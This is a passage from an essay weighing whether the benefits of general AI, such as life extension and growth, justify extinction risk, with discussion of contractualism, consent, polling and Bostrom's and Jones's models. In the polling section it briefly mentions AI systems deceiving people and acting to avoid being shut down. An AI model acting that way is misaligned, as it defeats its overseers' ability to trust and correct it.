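Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, offers a way to test such replies together. Under this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer explains that people can reasonably object only on behalf of single individuals, so they can't add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. Nor can anyone reasonably reject a principle for burdening him if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It is therefore wrong to kill one person to spare ten million others a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

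Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when, unlike in Bob's case, nobody knows who will die. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view, which judges by people's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death.

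If we judge by outcomes (the ex post view), we should choose the first, safe vaccine. The second, risky one will almost certainly kill at least one child, and about a thousand on average, and death gives a child a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg does. Frick chooses the second. Suppose that for one child, Ann, a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, and the risky one gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the risky one, and the same is true for every other child. Afterwards we could tell even the parents of a child who died that, when we chose, the risky vaccine offered their child the better prospects.

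In a version with general AI, each person's life is worth 10 without the system. If developers build it, there is a 90% chance that each life is worth 15 and a 10% chance that everyone dies, so everyone gains in expectation.

Frick's view permits the developers to build, since a 90% chance of a life worth 15 gives everyone a prospect of 13.5, up from 10. Contractualists who judge by outcomes would forbid building if the deaths were independent, because about 800 million people would die. But here the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to 1, and notes that otherwise even a contractualist who judges by outcomes might discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is. If so, the complaint against building is 10% of a life worth 10, or 1, while the complaint against not building is 90%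 of the lost gain of 5, or 4.5. Both views then permit building.

This result is strange. Suppose that the same benefit came with a separate one-in-a-billion risk of death for each person. On average, about eight people would die, and the chance of at least one death would be 99.97%. A contractualist who judges by outcomes would have to forbid that project but could permit the one with a 10% chance of killing everybody. This is a poor basis for a case for general AI, but it does show that contractualism, at least in these forms, doesn't rule out a project simply because its worst outcome is so bad.

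One of several ways to resist this argument is to question whether 0 is the right value for extinction. Frick treats a million vaccinations as a million separate gambles, and when Ann dies in one of them, her family and almost all the other children live on. If she dies in the AI gamble, everyone she loves dies with her. She can object to that on her own behalf, without appealing to the sum of other people's losses. If she counts everyone's death as more than four and a half times as bad as her own death alone, her prospects with the system fall below 10 and she has reason to reject it. Many people would probably count it that way, though nobody knows how many.

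Rüger has a different objection to judging by prospects. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them fragile. He will either shoot at the fragile box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the hostages in them and reducing the value of each of their lives to 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the fragile box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the fragile box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest, so Frick has to let the unknown person die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter. The AI gamble escapes part of this objection because a deadly system would kill everyone, rather than sacrifice one person to spare the others.

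Yet this reasoning may still give too much weight to ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* recommends discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by our uncertainty. Suppose the companies' training method is already bound to produce a system that kills people, and the 10% only expresses researchers' uncertainty about it. Then nobody ever had a real 90% chance of survival, and the developers couldn't use that figure to discount people's complaints. They would have to find out what their method does before discounting any complaint.

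People also differ in how much risk they will bear for a given gain. Scharding (2020) argues that some of them could reasonably reject contractualists' proposed risk thresholds, and suggests using the population's average attitude to risk. That average may be a sensible basis for policy, but a cautious person can still object that the developer has put her life at a risk that other people accept and she does not.

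She might object to that even if the odds were good. Endörfer, following Kumar, allows people to reject a principle because of the significance of permitting a kind of conduct, apart from its consequences. A principle that let a few companies risk everyone's life whenever their own calculations favored it would give everyone else no say over whether they live.

### Who could give consent

Contractualists ask what people could reasonably reject, which can be worked out without consulting anyone, whereas consent requires people to actually agree. In medicine, each patient can accept or refuse a treatment individually, but a developer of general AI can't limit the risk of extinction to the people who accept it.

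Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006, as Häggström recounts, that if everyone affected by a large project has a veto, one refusal stops it, and with enough people someone will always refuse. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" no longer fits. Häggström adds that giving everyone a veto would have halted the technical progress that made the world rich.

That last point doesn't rule out a narrower veto, covering only projects with a real chance of killing everyone. Such a veto would not have blocked railways or vaccines. But even a narrow veto fails when doing nothing is also deadly. If general AI were the only protection against a plague that was about to kill everyone, one person could cause everyone else's death by refusing to agree to it.

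Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, the closest analogy in the literature. Pak-Hang Wong examined it in 2016. A country that dimmed the sunlight to cool the planet would change the weather for people who had never heard of the plan and could not opt out. A government could scale back such a project if it went badly, but people might not be able to switch off a misaligned superintelligence.

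Häggström's fallback is collective consent. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he writes that this would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject. He says we have neither. There is also no worldwide electorate, and voters in the United States or China can't consent on behalf of Kenyans.

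Children make up about 30% of humanity, so even two-thirds of all adults would be less than half of all people. Parents consent for their children in medicine, but within limits. They can accept a dangerous operation for a dying child, but they cannot enter a healthy child in a dangerous experiment to help others. Whether they could accept the risk from general AI for a healthy ten-year-old therefore depends on what she stands to gain and how much danger she faces without it, which a vote doesn't settle.

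A majority vote to accept the risk does not mean that the dissenters have agreed to it, either. But a majority can have authority, the right to decide for a group whose members disagree. People who lose an election usually have reason to accept the result, partly because they can campaign to reverse it, which would be impossible after extinction. However, the majority would be risking their own lives too, unlike a majority that votes to sacrifice a minority. A vote to prohibit would also bind dissenters, including sick people who would gladly take the risk for a cure. A solid majority would be a far better basis for going ahead than a company's private decision, but it would give only the public's permission, and some of the people at risk would still have refused.

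### What surveys show

Pollsters have asked Americans about advanced AI many times since 2025. The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several wordings. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll about a bill in Congress. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

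| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (30% never); 16% at normal commercial speed or faster |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters, from opt-in panels | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
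| Data for Progress, September 2026 | over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, reported October 2026 | US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% say high |

Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents were a little less opposed to "expert-level" AI, which is close to general AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI and another 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety.

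Support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Against mandatory safety standards, it lost by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, likewise found that people want to slow AI down but that very few want to stop it completely. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". The 63% therefore doesn't establish that the public wants prohibition. But voters who prefer standards to a ban on the next model haven't agreed to a superintelligence, and the institute's 82% suggests that most of them would refuse one until somebody could control it.

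The evidence is mixed on whether better-informed people would be more willing to accept the risk. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measured belief in alarming abilities. People who work in AI and people who described their own knowledge as advanced were more open to unrestricted development. Overall, 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI, more likely because they doubted the danger than because they didn't mind it.

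None of these polls asked people whether they would accept a given probability of death in exchange for a benefit. Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and a poll could test that guess. Even a large majority for the gamble wouldn't amount to consent, because people answering an online panel aren't authorising anything, and about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States.

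Polls are evidence that the public has not consented. Consent requires people to agree, and only 16% of respondents in Bryson Gillette's poll wanted superhuman AI developed at normal commercial speed or faster. A developer could dispute the poll's wording, or argue that people would change their minds if they understood the benefits, but it couldn't honestly claim that the public has already agreed.

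## Can longer lives and greater wealth justify the risk?

A developer who expects people to accept the risk once they understand the benefits has to say what the benefits are. The largest proposed benefit is a cure for ageing. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Häggström describes it, centres on the hope that AI will compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom's 2014 book did much to describe the danger of AI. Surprisingly, his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates that, in his simplest model, such progress could be worth an extinction risk of up to 97% to the people now alive.

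He starts from the premise that nobody is safe now. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and unless something changes, everyone else alive today will die within decades. He therefore objects to comparing the development of general AI to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is unharmed. He compares it instead to a risky bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. She might die during the operation, but if it works, she will have many more years in better health.

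The comparison matters because premise 3 allows such an operation. If ordinary ageing counts as the disease, the exception for larger catastrophes might cover general AI even when there is no war or plague to avert.

Whether ending ageing could justify the risk of extinction depends on whose losses count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist in any case. On his figures, the average person would lose 40 years of life if humanity went extinct tomorrow, and about 1,360 if ageing were never cured. By that measure, ageing is a much greater catastrophe than extinction. Unlike extinction, deaths from old age leave other people to carry on, but Bostrom defers the question of future people to later work.

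### The life-expectancy test

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. (He doesn't separate general AI from superintelligence, because he thinks the argument is the same for both.) Launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive, adjusted for the quality of their lives, if

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁) / (q₁·m₀)

- *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
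- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- *q₀* and *q₁* measure how good a year of life is without superintelligence and after a successful launch.

If someone's yearly chance of dying stays at *m*, they can expect to live another 1/*m* years. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. That makes the current yearly chance of dying, *m₀*, 1/40, or 2.5%. He assumes that success would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's chance at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, or 1/1,400. People could then expect to live another 1,400 years.

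Suppose life gets longer but no better, so that *q₀* and *q₁* are equal. Launching offers a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years, and not launching offers 40. Launching gives more years on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

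The heart patient would face the same odds if she had four months to live and the operation offered nearly twelve years. By this test, she should have the operation even if it killed 96 in 100 patients. Some people would, but a patient could prefer four certain months with her family without having miscalculated.

The 97% limit applies to the probability of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100%. This holds only if the survivors get long lives worth having. A system that kept people alive in misery could be worse for them than death, but the test cannot represent that outcome because it gives death a value of zero and every year of life a positive value.

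### What the 97% depends on

Nearly all of the 97% comes from the 1,400 years, so the figure depends on how much people value years that far away. Economists often use a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom uses 3% a year in several of his more detailed models. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year now.

A discount rate of 3% lowers the limit in the simple test from 97% to about 44%. (This and the other adjusted limits are new calculations from Bostrom's figures, not results he reports.) The value of a remaining life becomes 1/(*m* + 0.03) instead of 1/*m*, so a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 present years and one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, and the limit is 1 − 18.2/32.6. The limit stays at 97% for anyone who thinks it irrational to care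 less about their later years just because they come later.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many, even without discounting. Bostrom gives the example of a coin toss that doubles your remaining life on heads and kills you on tails, which few people would accept. He models this by making the value of *L* years proportional to *L*^(1−γ), where a higher γ means that extra years lose value faster. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. The limit on *x* becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ), which is about 93% when γ is 0.26 and 51% when it is 0.8. As γ approaches 1, the limit falls toward zero.

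Someone with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would accept a coin toss between immediate death and any lifespan over 102 years. At a γ of 0.8, the same person would require more than 1,280 years. Bostrom takes 0.26 from research in health economics, where estimates usually lie between 0.15 and 0.35, so 0.8 is far outside the evidence. But many people would refuse such a toss for a century of life. The research also concerned lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about a choice to live for a thousand years.

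| How people value extra years | Limit if success gives 1,400 years | Limit if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| γ = 0.8 | 51% | 8% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate and γ = 0.26 | 35% | 11% |
| 3% discount rate and γ = 0.8 | 11% | 3% |

The bottom right-hand figure is close to Aaronson's 2%, but it takes three cautious assumptions together to get there. The limit is 61% with a discount rate of 3%, a γ of 0.26 and life twice as good after success, the settings Bostrom uses when he introduces diminishing value. Someone who accepts his framework and the size of the benefits he assumes will find it hard to argue that a 10% risk is too high.

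The size of the benefit is easier to doubt. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, and Bostrom presents this as a consequence of very fast medical progress, not as a forecast from trial results. He calls the figure conservative because it assumes no reduction in accidents or infections and leaves out possibilities such as copying a mind into a computer. Suppose you think there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring such long lives, and that otherwise you would live your ordinary 40 years. If every year counts equally, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is still 77%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years. At a discount rate of 3%, it drops to 7%. Doubts about the medicine therefore weaken the argument only slightly unless people also discount the distant future or value extra years less.

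The model also assumes that everyone's chance of dying drops as soon as the AI is launched. But Bostrom says that medical advances from AI systems just short of general AI would probably take a long time to lower death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still have to make the treatments and get them to eight billion people. If that took ten years, the limit at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 31%.

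The limit also falls if people can expect to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gets his 40 years by assuming that ageing would then go untreated. If people now alive had an even chance of reaching the same 1,400 years through ordinary medicine or narrower AI, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would change the best time to launch. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them could expect to live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, though he finds it more plausible if general AI is still several decades away.

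### How many lives does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If a successful system would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. This is the strongest moral claim that supporters of fast development make. They can fairly ask anyone who wants a delay to consider those people as well as the people an unsafe system would kill.

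But waiting can also save lives. Sixty-two million people are about 0.8% of the world's eight billion. If a year of safety research lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, the delay would on average save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. So even someone who cares only about the living can have good reason to wait.

Bostrom works this out by supposing that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. It's worth waiting as long as the next year's fall in risk is greater than people's chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If *g* is the fraction removed each year and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

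(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best launch date under Bostrom's formula is about nine years away, when the risk would be 32%. Life expectancy would then be around 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 76 years for the risk to fall to 1% would reduce it to about 240, because 85% of the people now alive would have died by then.

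In Bostrom's results, long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. Very fast research soon makes the risk small, so there is no need to wait long. If research hardly progresses at all, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. For example, if the risk falls by 1% a year, the formula favours launching at once whenever the risk is below 69%. However, if the risk is extremely high and never falls, the model favours never launching. Most of the best delays he finds are under ten years.

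Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. At a 3% discount rate, the nine-year wait becomes about 15 years. If life after success would be much better, discounting can instead shorten the delay, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching at once. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by a twentieth each year, it would do so only if the risk were below 52%. Above that, waiting improves people's chance of getting that life.

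In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He concludes that in many cases they should build it quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it.

All these waiting times depend on how many people die while everyone waits, which Bostrom's model overstates. A yearly chance of death of 1/40 would kill 200 million of eight billion people in the first year, more than three times as many as really die. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, although most would come near the end of the 40 years that the average person may have left. This makes little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching, but a large difference to the choice between launching now and launching a few years later. If the risk falls by a twentieth each year, his formula favours launching at once when the risk is below 32%. With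 the real death rate of about 0.8% in place of 2.5%, that threshold drops to about 12%. The real death rate therefore favours waiting at a 20% risk, where Bostrom's rate favours launching at once. At a 10% risk, the real rate still favours launching at once, but only narrowly.

Counting deaths on both sides also assumes that a death from delaying AI is morally the same as a death from launching it. Many people would disagree. A developer whose system exterminated humanity would have killed people, whereas someone who declined to build it would have failed to save people from diseases he didn't cause. Supporters of fast development can reasonably reply that a ban is more than a failure to help. A government that forcibly kept a surgeon out of the operating theatre would share responsibility for her patient's death. But if her operation also had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the hospital,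 the government would be right to stop her, at least until it had asked the other patients whether they accepted the risk.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date to launch general AI differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may die during a ten-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old would probably survive. Someone who is poor or in constant pain has less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. Bostrom combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and would do better with an early launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date for the world as a whole earlier.

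Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less reason to favour waiting to build general AI, because on average they have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, but he says this only narrows the gap. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

It's less clear that the old are worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom answers by imagining two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 from a genetic disease unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less time. He thinks it is fairer to compare the total lengths of people's lives. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving, today's young can expect longer total lives than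 most of today's old, so this comparison also favours an early launch. For poor countries, where many infants die, he leaves the matter open.

Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If that were right, the best delay would be significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain from an early launch and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom thinks the idea is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful AI might remove. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but it doesn't show whether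 anyone would want to live for centuries.

The larger problem with the argument from priority is that the people it gives extra weight might not get the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats that question as outside his paper, even though it can change the answer. If a poor farmer has a 1% chance of receiving the treatment after a successful launch and otherwise lives her ordinary 40 years, the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to 25%. At a discount rate of 3%, it falls below 1%. Someone with no chance of receiving the treatment, and no other benefit to expect, has no reason to accept any risk. Giving priority to such people would count in favour of waiting, at least until somebody had guaranteed them a share.

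### What if AI only made people rich?

Life extension is the most ambitious promise of general AI, and economic growth is a more familiar one. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk it would be rational to accept for much faster growth. In his first model, society decides how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use.

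Another year of using the AI raises income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction, so the choice depends on how much people value their lives compared with their income. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000. Continuing is worthwhile as long as that multiple is smaller than the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10% / 1% = 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them while being alive matters at least as much, so they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10.

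How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer at a 4% risk. (Economists write this as γ = 2, where γ describes the value of income, not of years of life as in Bostrom's paper.) If the AI carried a 2% risk for each year of use, the ratio would be only five. Since a year of an American's life is already worth six years of consumption, the best choice would be never to use it.

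That last answer is for an average American. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to accept the risk, since extra income is worth more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times what they consume in a year, so even at a yearly risk of 2% the AI would be worth using for a while. As with Bostrom's argument from priority, this strengthens the case for building only if the growth reaches the poor.

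Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With the AI, growth rises to 10% a year, or people become infinitely rich immediately. In some versions, the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking in each case.

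| How extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the column for infinite wealth, when γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than growth of 10%, because money can do a person only so much good. With γ at 2, Jones's assumptions put an average American's well-being at 6 on a scale where infinite wealth gives 7, and gaining the extra 1 is not worth a large risk of losing the 6. Under logarithmic utility there is no such limit, so any chance of infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values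 of γ above 1.

Halving the death rate makes much more difference. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives give people more years to enjoy what they have, and the value of an extra year doesn't fall the way the value of extra money does as people get richer. Jones writes that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If lives became twice as long at constant quality and nobody discounted the future, the gain would justify a risk of up to 50%. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate would justify a risk of 25% even without extra growth.

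A company that promises only prosperity has a weak case for risking extinction, unless people value extra income much more than economists usually suppose. Its case would be far stronger if it could credibly promise to halve death rates, but it would still have to show that there is no safer way to get the same medical advances.

Jones says that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration, and he doesn't claim to answer whether society should shut AI down. He admits that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that the acceptable risk could be lower for people who disagree. He also leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. After correcting a coding error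 in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year to make AI safer could be justified if the danger comes within the next two decades, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, at least 1% is worth spending even if future generations are given no weight. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of output per head. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

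These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a person can think a 25% risk is worth taking for a life twice as long and still want to spend heavily to reduce it first. If the benefits of AI are as large as Bostrom hopes, then making sure that people live to enjoy them is also very valuable.

### Is a higher life expectancy enough?

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% chance of extinction is acceptable. He has replied to critics that the test shows only what would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and his paper says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without having to defend it, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to analyse the interests of existing people first. His complaint has some force, because the paper also says without qualification that surgery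 is the appropriate analogy. But a reader can reject a policy of haste and still learn something from the calculations.

A more substantial objection is that people want things other than a long and pleasant life. They want their children to be happy and the human world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom considers only part of this. He says grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so these preferences could roughly cancel out. That doesn't cover a living person's wish for humanity to survive. If someone valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of her own life, her limit would be 49% instead of 97%.

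Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, and he sees his person-affecting analysis as only one part of a more complex ethical view. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. But people can care less about the future and still care whether there is one.

Häggström calls it paternalism to argue that people who refuse the gamble are confused and would accept it if they thought clearly about how much they want to live. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95% chance of killing everyone to give them a chance at long lives. People may well be confused about such an unfamiliar choice, but that would be a reason to inform them and ask again rather than decide for them.

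The test also treats two very different gambles as equal. In one, there is a 96% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the other, a fair lottery picks 4% of people to live for 1,400 years, and the rest die. Each person has the same prospects in both, and Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the test favours both. Yet almost everyone would call the second an atrocity, because it kills more than seven billion people for the benefit of the rest. The first is worse in one way, since it would probably leave nobody alive.

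Bostrom replies that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. He adds that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the test leaves out. If such considerations can count against the lottery, a critic can raise others against the launch, such as the difference between risking your own life and risking someone else's.

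The surgery comparison leaves out that difference. The heart patient decides about her own operation and can time it to suit her age and health. A launch would put all eight billion people at risk at once, though most of them have decades to live and many would rather wait until it could be done more safely.

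## Do future generations change the answer?

The surgery comparison also leaves out everybody who hasn't been born yet. The rest of the world carries on if the heart patient dies, but if a launch kills all eight billion people, nobody will ever be born again. Bostrom says he might never work out the best launch date with future generations included, but his earlier work suggests the answer. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count too, whoever lives them, which makes it much harder to justify building soon but also hard to justify never building.

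### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believes most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

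The number of deaths alone can't explain his judgement. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But the second war would also prevent all the descendants those 80 million could have had. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so almost all of its possible history is still to come.

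*A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes a more modest estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco. If humanity lasts another 10 million years, as a typical successful species does, and its population doesn't grow much, about a quadrillion people (10^15) will have lived in total. By that count, a nuclear war that caused extinction would be about a million times worse than one that killed a billion people.

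Adding up happiness leads to what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. But he points out that people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could still share his view of the two wars if they care about science, art and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead.

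It is harder to say whom extinction would wrong, apart from those it kills. People who never exist can't miss anything. Parfit looked for a theory that explains our duties to future generations without absurd results, but he admits he didn't find one. So someone who takes a person-affecting view can refuse to count the lost generations without making any obvious mistake.

### How long a delay is worth

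*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars. With technology that researchers had at least outlined, a computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second. Bostrom also gives an estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a person can be simulated. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

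Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should focus on lowering the risk of losing the good future, rather than on reaching it sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. If the good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose a hundredth of it. Lowering the risk of losing it altogether by one percentage point would save the same amount in expectation. Bostrom accordingly says that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

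By the previous section's count of deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a billion years of future are at stake, lowering the risk by one in a billion is enough to justify the same delay.

These numbers depend on how long the future would last if the launch went well. With Sagan and Turco's 10 million years, a percentage point of extinction risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. If humanity still faced a 1% chance of extinction every century after a successful launch, it could expect to last about 10,000 years, and a percentage point would be worth about a century, which is still longer than any pause anyone has seriously proposed. But if people discount the future at 3% a year, as in some of Bostrom's recent models, a percentage point is worth only four months. Bostrom wrote in 2003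 that his conclusion holds with some discounting, but it doesn't hold at 3%. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, since being born later doesn't make a person's pain matter less.

The argument also depends on waiting being otherwise safe. If a year's delay increases the danger from war or engineered disease by more than it reduces the danger from AI, launching is better on the impersonal view, however many lives are at stake.

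Häggström finds the focus on people alive today in Bostrom's recent paper very uncharacteristic of him. But Bostrom already wrote in his 2003 paper that someone who cares only about existing people should care more about speed, while someone who counts all future lives equally should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. His advice differs between the two papers mainly because he counts different people in each.

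### What would be lost by never building

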